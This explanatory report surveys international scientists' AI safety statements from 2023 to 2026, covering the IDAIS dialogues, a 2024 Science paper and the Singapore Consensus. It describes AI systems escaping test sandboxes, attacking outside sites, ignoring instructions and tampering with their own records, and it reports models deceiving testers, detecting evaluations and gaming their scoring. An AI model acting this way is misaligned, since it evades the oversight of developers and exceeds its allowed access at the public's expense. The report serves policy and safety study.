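# International scientists' consensus statements on AI safety research, 2023 to 2026

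## What the statements are and how they came about

Since October 2023, groups of AI scientists from China, North America, Europe and elsewhere have published joint documents on the dangers of AI and the research that might contain them. The longest series comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), closed meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that have been held five times. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024, and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference that Singapore organised in 2025 and repeated in 2026.

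The same few people recur across the statements. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first dialogue, and all four sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

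### Why 2023

General-purpose AI means systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave most people their first direct experience of one, and the systems kept improving quickly. The scientists at the first dialogue warned in a statement that users could easily get around developers' safety filters and that future systems might escape human control altogether. Their partner, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published the statement as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

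On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first of its kind. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), its purpose was to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The countries present agreed a joint declaration recognising AI's opportunities and risks and the need to act together.

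CHAI published the first dialogue's statement on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The *Science* article appeared on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul, and the University of Oxford (2024) complained in its announcement of the article that world leaders had done too little since Bletchley. These documents were partly attempts to influence governments while they were negotiating. This helps explain why most of them mix findings about risk with demands for regulation and money, though it doesn't make the science in them worse.

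### The Pugwash model and Track 2 dialogue

The organisers had the Pugwash conferences in mind as a precedent. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet and propose ways to reduce the nuclear danger, and the first conference took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, presents the IDAIS meetings as a similar exchange for AI. He credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among others, and recalls that they won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels isn't a neutral observer, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue, but the scientists draw the comparison themselves. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing,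 they recalled that scientists and governments had together helped to avert thermonuclear catastrophe and asked for similar coordination again.

Diplomats call this sort of meeting a Track 2 dialogue, unofficial talks in which experts from different countries try to inform official diplomacy. Such talks are attractive largely because the participants don't commit their governments to anything, so they can explore positions that no official could yet put forward.

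In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advised organisers of such meetings, drawing on research about comparable past events and literature on Track 2 diplomacy. Their guide has the same date as the first dialogue's statement, which Fynn Heide also signed. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the non-profit FAR.AI, Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the first dialogue and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted the series since. The Forum began as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024.

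For each round, the organisers typically invite a few dozen people, mostly computer scientists with some specialists in law and international relations. The participants first discuss technical and policy questions, then draft and sign a common text. At several rounds they then presented the text to people in power. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the second day in Beijing, when the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI.

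The meetings differ from Pugwash in including executives. Governments owned the nuclear weapons that worried the Pugwash scientists, but private companies build most frontier AI, so the scientists have to persuade companies as well as officials.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the method works. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang claims that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as references when making policy. Zhang is a founder of the series, and he did not cite a specific rule. His claim is stronger evidence that officials read the statements than that the statements changed anything.

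### Two research communities

Much of the argument about these documents concerns two kinds of danger. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, sexual deepfakes or damage to users' mental health. Extreme risks are possible harms on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or permanent loss of human control. AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with fairness, rights, accountability and the distribution of AI's harms and benefits. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. That definition could also cover nearly all of AI ethics, and people disagree about how broad it should be.

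AI ethics and AI safety researchers started from different evidence. Those in ethics mostly studied systems already in use, such as software that scored criminal defendants or face recognition that failed more often on darker-skinned women, and could measure who bore the errors. This led them to study law, institutions and the power of the companies involved. Many safety researchers began by asking what a future machine more capable than people might do if its designers had specified its goals badly. Ethics researchers could see this as speculation that drew money and attention away from people already hurt, while safety researchers could see a focus on current systems as poor preparation for irreversible harm. The divide has never been complete. After Bletchley, the UK's national academies, in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, asked for systems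 to mitigate both the immediate impacts of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk. Bengio and Russell also signed a declaration with The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, and with Kate Crawford and Alondra Nelson, two well-known scholars of AI's social effects. The signatories named mass surveillance and discrimination as harms already under way and asked for a wider definition of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects.

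### What kinds of document these are

The word "consensus" covers different kinds of agreement. At the IDAIS meetings, it means signing a statement. Nineteen people signed the first one, and each took responsibility for a text of about 480 English words. Texts this short are easy to sign and quote, but they leave little room for reasons, and a reader can't tell whether a missing topic was rejected, forgotten or cut for length.

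Twenty-five researchers wrote the *Science* paper, which the University of Oxford describes as an expert consensus paper. The consensus is among those twenty-five, who chose to write together. A journal article has room for argument and cited evidence, which the dialogue statements mostly lack.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda that its organisers built by consultation. Casper and Mindermann were two of the three lead writers for a steering committee of fourteen. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, from AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. All of them took part in their individual capacities, so an OpenAI or Alibaba employee's participation does not commit the company. Casper and Mindermann present the agenda as a scientific consensus on technical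 research and state that it is not a policy document, though they add a note that sorts the research topics by policy area. Being listed as a contributor is also a weaker endorsement than a signature, because the list shows who took part but not who favoured which item.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence chaired by Bengio. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The report later took its present name. For the second edition, published in February 2026, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed to the text. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026)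 say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these experts had full discretion over the content. The report sums up what researchers know about capabilities, risks and safeguards. Casper and Mindermann describe the Singapore Consensus as a complement to it, because a research agenda sets out what researchers should find out next.

Open letters that gather signatures online are a fifth kind, and the most famous. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories began with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner from Toronto who later joined several of the dialogues. The Center said it wanted to open up discussion and publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A later letter,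 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urged governments to set limits on how people may build and use AI. According to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, the letter's supporters included Nobel Prize winners, former heads of state, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry.

Such letters are good evidence that a worry is widespread. They are much less useful for learning what scientists from different countries can agree on after discussion, since most people who sign an online letter can only sign or decline to sign a finished text. A sentence about extinction also gives no guidance on which research to fund. The letters are therefore background here, and the main subjects are the signed statements, the *Science* article and the Singapore Consensus, with the International AI Safety Report as a standard of comparison.

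### The documents in order

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the places and dates of the first four dialogues and names the hosts in Venice and Shanghai. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names the hosts in Beijing, and CHAI names the partners at Ditchley Park. Tsinghua University's *Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing wide-scale harm to society* (2026, in Chinese) gives the place, dates and hosts of the fifth dialogue and reprints its statement. Word counts are approximate and refer to the English versions.

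| Date | Document | Place | Convener or authors | Kind and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | First IDAIS statement ("IDAIS-Oxford") | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, with CHAI, FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation | Signed statement, 480 words |
| 10–11 March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing, on red lines | Beijing | Safe AI Forum and Beijing Academy of AI | Signed statement, 630 words |
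| 20 May 2024 | "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" | Published in *Science* | 25 authors | Journal article, a few pages |
| September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice, on AI safety as a global public good | Venice | Safe AI Forum and Berggruen Institute | Signed statement, 1,400 words |
| April 2025 (meeting) | Singapore Consensus, first edition | Singapore | Singapore | Research agenda in three areas |
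| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai, on deception by AI systems | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Signed statement with three calls for action |
| 17–19 April 2026 (meeting) | IDAIS-London, on AI-enabled attacks | Royal Society, London | Safe AI Forum and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Signed statement, 1,500 words |
| July 2026 (meeting 18–19 May) | Singapore Consensus, second edition | Singapore | Singapore | Research agenda in four areas, with a companion report on AI agents; over 90 pages |

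A "red line", in the Beijing entry, is a behaviour or use of AI that its proponents say must never be allowed.

Accounts of these meetings don't always match. Gardels wrongly puts the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, but CHAI and IDAIS both place it at Ditchley Park. The names are easy to confuse, and a government summit on AI was held at Bletchley within weeks of the dialogue. The error matters somewhat because it makes an unofficial gathering of scientists look like part of that summit. IDAIS dates the Venice meeting to 5–8 September and FAR.AI to 6–8 September, a trivial difference.

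The dialogue statements roughly tripled in length between 2023 and 2026 and became more specific, moving from a general warning to a text about two kinds of attack. The Singapore Consensus became broader over the same period.

### Three disputed questions

The most familiar disagreement is over what the documents cover. Critics from AI ethics suspect that scientists who focus first on catastrophic risks will leave discrimination or deepfakes to others. Anyone can check this by reading the documents, though the answer may well differ between a 480-word statement and a 90-page agenda.

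Who wrote the statements is harder to determine, because the lists of names show who attended but little about who drafted the text or who was never invited. This matters for judging how international the statements are, since the same four founders are listed first in one document after another.

A hundred people who contribute to a list of research topics may have agreed that these topics should be funded before others, or only that each topic is worth somebody's time, which is much easier to agree on.

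## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the case for starting with catastrophic risks

The founders of the dialogues started with catastrophic risks rather than discrimination, privacy violations or deepfakes, which were already doing visible damage in 2023. They did so partly because they thought catastrophic risks were the worst danger and partly because they thought rival governments could agree about them.

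### Why begin with catastrophe

Washington and Beijing disagree about what people may say online, how closely the state may watch its citizens and who should lead in military technology. A joint statement on most AI questions would therefore raise disputes over values from the start. But neither government wants a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help, or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, compares AI safety to nuclear safety. Euronews (2025) quotes him as saying that rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries".

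Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026) that an international agreement is in countries' "rational interest" because "you want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa". This goes further than Xue's point that each state would like the other to be careful, because Bengio expects each to accept limits in exchange, which is much harder. Two governments can both fear a disaster and still race towards it if each suspects that the other will cheat. A shared fear may be enough to start talks, but a deal also needs some way to check that each side is complying, and much of the work in the later dialogues was on that problem.

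The danger also crosses borders. In the Bletchley Declaration, printed in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023), governments called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". People can copy an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run) into any country, and a pathogen released in one place can infect people elsewhere. A country with strict rules is therefore only partly protected if others have none. The scientists call AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it, which is why countries tend to underfund it. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice, they asked states to treat safety research as an area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI's capabilities.

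Timing is another reason to start with catastrophic risks. Officials can usually wait for accidents and tighten the rules afterwards, but this fails if the first accident is irreversible. The same reasoning would justify precautions against almost any imagined danger, so it needs some evidence that this one is real. There was little such evidence in 2023. In February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. He co-founded the dialogues, so he is not a neutral source, but his claim is about experiments that other researchers can repeat.

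The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence from governments for the argument, since both the United States and China were among the 28 countries that agreed to it (UK government, 2023). Chinese officials have also repeatedly raised the need for human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects such remarks, including one that people must keep the ability "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI is an advocacy group, so it had a reason to look for encouraging remarks.

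Other evidence is less favourable to the case for starting with catastrophic risks. At the Paris summit of February 2025, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI adds that talk of current harms was muted too, so Paris doesn't show that governments found present harms any easier to agree on. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that are a bigger problem for the organisers' case. They drew over 1,500 written submissions before an intergovernmental AI meeting in 2026. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI.

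The organisers' case for starting with catastrophic risks depends on states finding these the easiest risks to agree on. States have agreed on them in general terms, and scientists have reached agreement more easily than their governments have.

### Oxford and Beijing: from registration to red lines

The nineteen people who signed the first statement in October 2023 mainly wanted governments to be informed about how AI was being developed and used. According to the text published by CHAI, they asked for compulsory registration of every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of each frontier developer's information security and model safety. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and their predictions of how a system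 would behave in outside tests and after release. Regulators could later compare these predictions with the system's actual behaviour to learn whether the developer understood it.

The signatories also asked for "clear red lines", but didn't say what the lines were. If a system crossed one, it and all its copies would have to be shut down immediately, and governments would cooperate to keep such shutdowns possible. In the announcement, Russell said bluntly that developers who could not show that their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems."

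Five months later in Beijing the scientists named five lines, and called the list non-exhaustive. In the text from IDAIS they are:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should act in ways that "unduly increase its power and influence".
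- Assisting weapon development: no system should make it substantially easier for anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

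To enforce the lines, each government would register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, and national regulators would adopt requirements in line with a global standard. International auditors would then check whether each country's rules met that standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The scientists also wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for instance by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

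Loss of market access is the only penalty the Beijing signatories specified, and it would be weakest against the United States and China, the countries the plan most needs to constrain. They have the largest domestic markets, so exclusion would hurt them least, and other countries could not easily impose it on them. Each would also have to trust an audit involving the other. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account, records that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, which falls short of accepting an audit.

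### Venice and Shanghai: who checks, and how

According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the Venice meeting in September 2024 was about mechanisms for enforcing the Beijing red lines. The participants made three proposals.

Under the heading of emergency preparedness, the scientists proposed an international body in which national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a planned response. They wanted states to agree on these measures regardless of how soon advanced AI arrives. That was shrewd, because governments could sign even if one expected advanced AI in 2027 and another in 2050.

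Under their safety assurance framework, states would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, its developer would have to submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system's design is safe, like those engineers prepare in other safety-critical industries. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Monitoring would continue afterwards, with automatic checks that shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the safety case didn't cover.

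The scientists did not want to rely on testing alone because it gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the testers may have looked in the wrong place.

The Venice text exists in two versions, which differ on how strong a safety case must be. The IDAIS version requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The version Gardels printed requires developers to show a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner. A careful written argument might meet that second standard, but the IDAIS version requires numbers that scientists can't yet provide with much confidence for a large AI model.

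The remaining proposal was that a wide range of governments and philanthropists fund independent research on safety and verification, so that no single state would control it. Verification is hard because a government that lets a rival examine its best model may be giving the model away. The scientists therefore asked for privacy-preserving methods, which would let a state confirm a developer's test results, or a rival's declaration of a large training run, without seeing the model. They suggested independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. They argued that trusted verification had made specific agreements between hostile states possible before and could do so again.

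The July 2025 dialogue in Shanghai was about deception by AI systems, and IDAIS summarises its statement as three demands. Developers should provide safety assurance through evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. The international community should set "global verifiable red lines", with a body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should find ways to build systems that are safe by design. The demand for verifiable red lines went beyond the scientists' earlier Beijing statement, which had set out prohibitions and left the tests for later.

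Concordia AI's *Special Edition* finds much of the Shanghai statement familiar but notes one real change. Earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories claimed that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, so its praise for a "growing consensus" deserves some scepticism, but its comparison of the texts is accurate.

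### London: two attacks and a forecast

The fifth dialogue took place in April 2026. Tsinghua University posted the dialogue's declaration in English and Chinese on 27 May, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) followed on 3 June. The declaration is about human attackers. Its signatories predict that "non-state actors with minimal capacity", a term they use for individuals and criminal groups as well as terrorists, will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within the next year. This prediction can be checked in the spring of 2027, and it is easier to check than most statements in the series.

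The signatories want governments to harden critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and to build their own capacity to evaluate frontier systems. Governments and developers should jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reaches one would be tested before release, and its developer would hold it back where necessary, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Delay matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Developers should give vetted defenders early access so that they can fix weaknesses first, and should check the identity of people who use the most capable models. The signatories also ask for shared intelligence about attacks, across borders where possible, and for long-term public investment in digital infrastructure.

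They ask for most of the same things on biology and add several. Governments should coordinate on compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, so that suppliers notice when a customer asks for part of a dangerous pathogen. Only vetted users should have access to the riskiest biological capabilities and datasets until defences improve. Authorities should get early access to models that might help people misuse biology, under tiers of oversight like the safety levels of laboratories. Spending on detection and response should focus particularly on regions with weak biosecurity.

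The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. The demands in the two versions match closely, so the difference looks like a mistake rather than a disagreement. The signatories don't explain either estimate.

The London text doesn't contain the phrase "red line", and it has nothing on how one state would verify another's compliance. Between the Beijing and Shanghai statements, the emphasis had moved steadily from naming dangers to checking whether the rules were kept. In the London text, each leading country tests models for itself, and much of the rest of the text is about defence. This may be realistic, because a government can strengthen its hospitals and power grid without having to trust other governments.

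Rival companies took up part of the agenda soon afterwards. According to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to prevent people from making bioweapons with AI. This fits the idea that rivals, at least corporate ones, can easily agree on preventing a shared catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the London declaration influenced them.

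### What the scientists ask of researchers

The five texts consist mostly of requests to governments and companies. The requests to researchers are shorter, and they changed as the signatories came to see the danger as nearer.

| Statement | When the signatories expect the danger | Research they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | "In the coming decades" | Systems that follow their designers' intent and appropriate norms, withstand attacks and rare failures, and stay under human control |
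| Beijing, 2024 | "Within our lifetimes" | Tests for each red line, automated evaluation with human oversight, exchanges of visiting researchers |
| Venice, 2024 | "At any time" | Foundational safety research, and ways to verify claims by developers and states |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Some systems already resist control | Systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | "Within the next year" for cyberattacks | Stronger safeguards, filtering of dangerous biology from training data, defences against attacks |

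In 2023 the scientists asked for solutions to the central technical problem of keeping a very capable system under control, but by 2026 they were asking for measures that would gain time. One is data filtering, which means removing dangerous biological information from a model's training data. They say it isn't a durable solution by itself but could slow the spread of dangerous knowledge while researchers work on better safeguards. Only the Oxford and Beijing statements, and one of the two versions of the Venice statement, give a figure for the funding, which is a third of AI research budgets.

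### Could anyone check the red lines?

The word "unduly" makes the line on power seeking too vague to check as written. A trading program that makes money gains resources, a popular assistant gains influence over its users, and a coding agent that asks for more computing time gains capacity. Each may only be doing what it was built to do. An evaluator trying to tell due from undue gains would need a list of what counts as power (money, computing time, passwords, copies of itself), a limit for each item and somebody entitled to set the limits, none of which the Beijing signatories supplied.

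If someone did, evaluators could give a system a task that is easier to finish with more access than its operator has allowed, and record whether it takes that access. This test is workable, but it covers only a narrower rule, that no system may exceed its authorised access. That rule would not stop an owner from authorising a system to gather power on the owner's behalf.

The ban on helping with weapons also contains a vague word, "substantially", but researchers have made progress in making it measurable. They compare people who use an AI system with people who have only the internet. The signatories in London cited controlled studies of this kind, which found that AI substantially improved people's virology protocols. The studies don't prove that a system has crossed the line, because writing a protocol still falls short of designing a weapon.

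The rule on replication and improvement is clearer and stricter than it first appears, because it requires humans to both approve and assist. A company that approved its model's plan to build a successor but left the model to do the work alone would break the rule.

Deception causes the most trouble because a system that can consistently mislead its testers can pass every test, including the other four checks. According to Transformer, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that testing before release is getting harder because models increasingly detect when they are being studied. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was when the Beijing group met.

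The signatories knew the lines were unfinished and asked for methods to "operationalize" them before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have done some of this work. They wrote a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators, and an accompanying report applies it to 18 models. Concordia AI says the framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, manipulation and collusion. These include the subjects of four of the five Beijing lines, but Concordia AI's description doesn't list the other, power seeking, separately.

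### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, tested the cyberattack line in practice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reports that two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic later found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. UA.News' *Experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from internet* reports another case involving Australian government websites.

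Whether the agents crossed the line depends on which part of its wording one applies. The Beijing group wanted no system to "be able to" carry out damaging attacks on its own. The OpenAI models broke out of their test, found an outside target on the internet and attacked it, which is strong evidence of that ability. But the group also wrote of attacks "resulting in" serious losses, and there is much less evidence of those. Dong wrote in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that AI tests that summer "caused no known harm".

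The capability reading makes more sense, because a rule that applies only after serious losses can't prevent them, and the lines were meant for prevention. The London signatories had written in April that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Under the Beijing wording, that comes close to saying that systems had already crossed the line, but the signatories didn't make the connection, and no international body existed that could rule on it.

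The incidents also exposed a gap in the London declaration. The declaration focuses on malicious people who obtain a capable model, so it calls for identity checks and vetted users. The July incidents happened while the developers still held the models, during the kind of testing the declaration recommends.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter on this problem. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) sets out their demands. They want developers to initially keep advanced models isolated from outside networks and under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public.

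Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and are weak evidence about existential risk. He is probably right about the cause, since better isolation would have contained the agents. But the red line concerns what a system can do once it is out, and the incidents provided useful evidence about that.

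### What followed, and the 2026 deadline

In February 2025, after the early dialogues, a group of leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. An official later confirmed that it had government support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of effort by Chinese policy figures, whose thinking developed through international discussion of frontier risks and through domestic priorities. The dialogues were part of that discussion, but nobody has measured how much they contributed to it.

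The idea of red lines reached a much wider public in September 2025 with the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but didn't specify the lines. Their list of dangers was broader than the Beijing statement's. Fudan University's *放心与放大* (2026) describes a matching appeal that covers engineered pandemics and national security but also disinformation and the manipulation of individuals, including children. The paper also finds that, three years on, earlier appeals for stronger regulation have had no clear effect and competition between models has become fiercer.

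By mid-October 2026 governments had announced no such agreement, and with eleven weeks left a binding one looked very unlikely. Existing measures were weaker or narrower. Six American companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal enforcement mechanism. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered the bloc's existing AI Act sufficient to address the risk of rogue systems. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai, the chair's statement urged that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase vague enough for nearly any government to sign. The most practical step came on 11 October, when, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, the Trump administration stopped preventing American developers from sharing unreleased models with Britain's AI Security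 Institute for safety tests. This partly meets the scientists' request in London for outside evaluation.

The October letter may be a better guide than the Call to what governments could agree on, because an inspector can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet but cannot yet check whether a system has unduly increased its power.

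## The 2024 paper on managing extreme AI risks and its research agenda

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, contains much of the reasoning that the dialogue statements leave out. All four founders of the dialogues helped write it. All but one of its twenty-five authors released an earlier version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023. The published version has a longer list of research problems and much more about regulation.

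### The argument

Bengio and colleagues begin with how fast AI was advancing. Each year, investment in training the best models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. The paper doesn't multiply these rates, but together they imply that the effective computing power behind a leading model was growing roughly tenfold a year. Bengio and colleagues saw no reason for progress to stop at human level, and they wanted people to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical domains by the end of the 2030s.

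Companies were also trying to make AI autonomous, meaning able to pursue goals and act in the world. Such a system could end up with a goal its developers never wanted. A criminal might give it a harmful goal, or the reward used in training might capture only part of what the designers meant, so that the system learns to follow instructions literally rather than as intended. It might also face situations its training never covered. If the system were skilled enough, people might be unable to stop it, because it could copy itself between servers, acquire money, gain allies or exploit security holes it had planted in other software.

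"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also describes a less dramatic route to the same result. Companies and armies that pay people to check an AI system's decisions may lose to rivals that don't, so people might gradually hand over control even if no AI system is hostile.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that researchers and governments were unprepared for these risks. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and training bigger models would not solve the open problems. Government rules were often voluntary, covered few countries and left out military systems and models still in development. The paper calls for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Outside auditors would have access from the start of a model's development, and developers would carry the burden of proof through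 safety cases, an idea that the Venice signatories took up four months later.

### How the forecasts look in 2026

The paper's statements about the share of safety papers and the state of regulation described the present, while its claims about fast progress, unwanted goals and loss of control were forecasts.

The forecast of fast progress has held up best. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023 they could manage only tasks lasting seconds. Anthropic publicly reported that its AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. These self-reported figures don't measure how much of the thinking the systems did. The newest models still fail at some debugging that experienced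 researchers can do, so AI doesn't yet outperform people at every task.

The evidence on unwanted goals is more mixed. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In the July attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, although OpenAI had told them to work separately. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This closely resembles the 2024 prediction that AI systems would adopt undesirable strategies as a means to an end. But the agents were working on a test that OpenAI had set them, so the incident is better evidence of bad methods than of a lasting hostile goal.

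No AI system has yet escaped human control irreversibly, and that forecast remains untested. Governments are somewhat better prepared than they were in 2024. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a code of practice. But according to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI companies' internal use of their own systems or don't specify what the companies must report.

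### Nine research problems

In the preprint the authors listed five research problems. The published list has nine, in two sets. Five are meant to make AI systems reliably safe:

- Oversight and honesty: capable systems get better at exploiting weak checks, for example by producing false but convincing output. A coding agent might write a program that passes the tests but doesn't do the job, and a busy reviewer might approve it.
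- Robustness: AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations, and larger models don't always do better. The authors cite work by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, who beat superhuman Go programs by training opponents to exploit their weaknesses.
- Interpretability and transparency: researchers can test large models only by trial and error and need to understand their inner workings. Two models might both refuse to help a burglar, one because it avoids causing harm and the other because it has detected a test. Their answers would look identical.
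- Inclusive AI development: developers need ways to reduce bias and take account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect. A medical assistant trained mostly on records from rich countries might recommend drugs that a rural clinic elsewhere can't get.
- Emerging challenges: future systems may fail in ways that researchers have so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory. An agent might, for instance, take over the program that scores it and award itself full marks.

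The other four are meant to help people measure danger or limit the damage when safety measures fail:

- Evaluating dangerous capabilities: researchers need to find out what a model can do, and preferably predict it before training. A model that fails to break into a test network may succeed once somebody gives it better tools.
- Evaluating alignment: a model's ability to do harm has to be distinguished from its tendency to do it. One example is the test for power seeking described earlier, in which an agent has the chance to take more access than its operator allowed.
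- Risk assessment: the same capability is more dangerous in some settings than in others. A model that finds software flaws is a greater threat to a hospital with old computers than to a bank that updates its systems daily.
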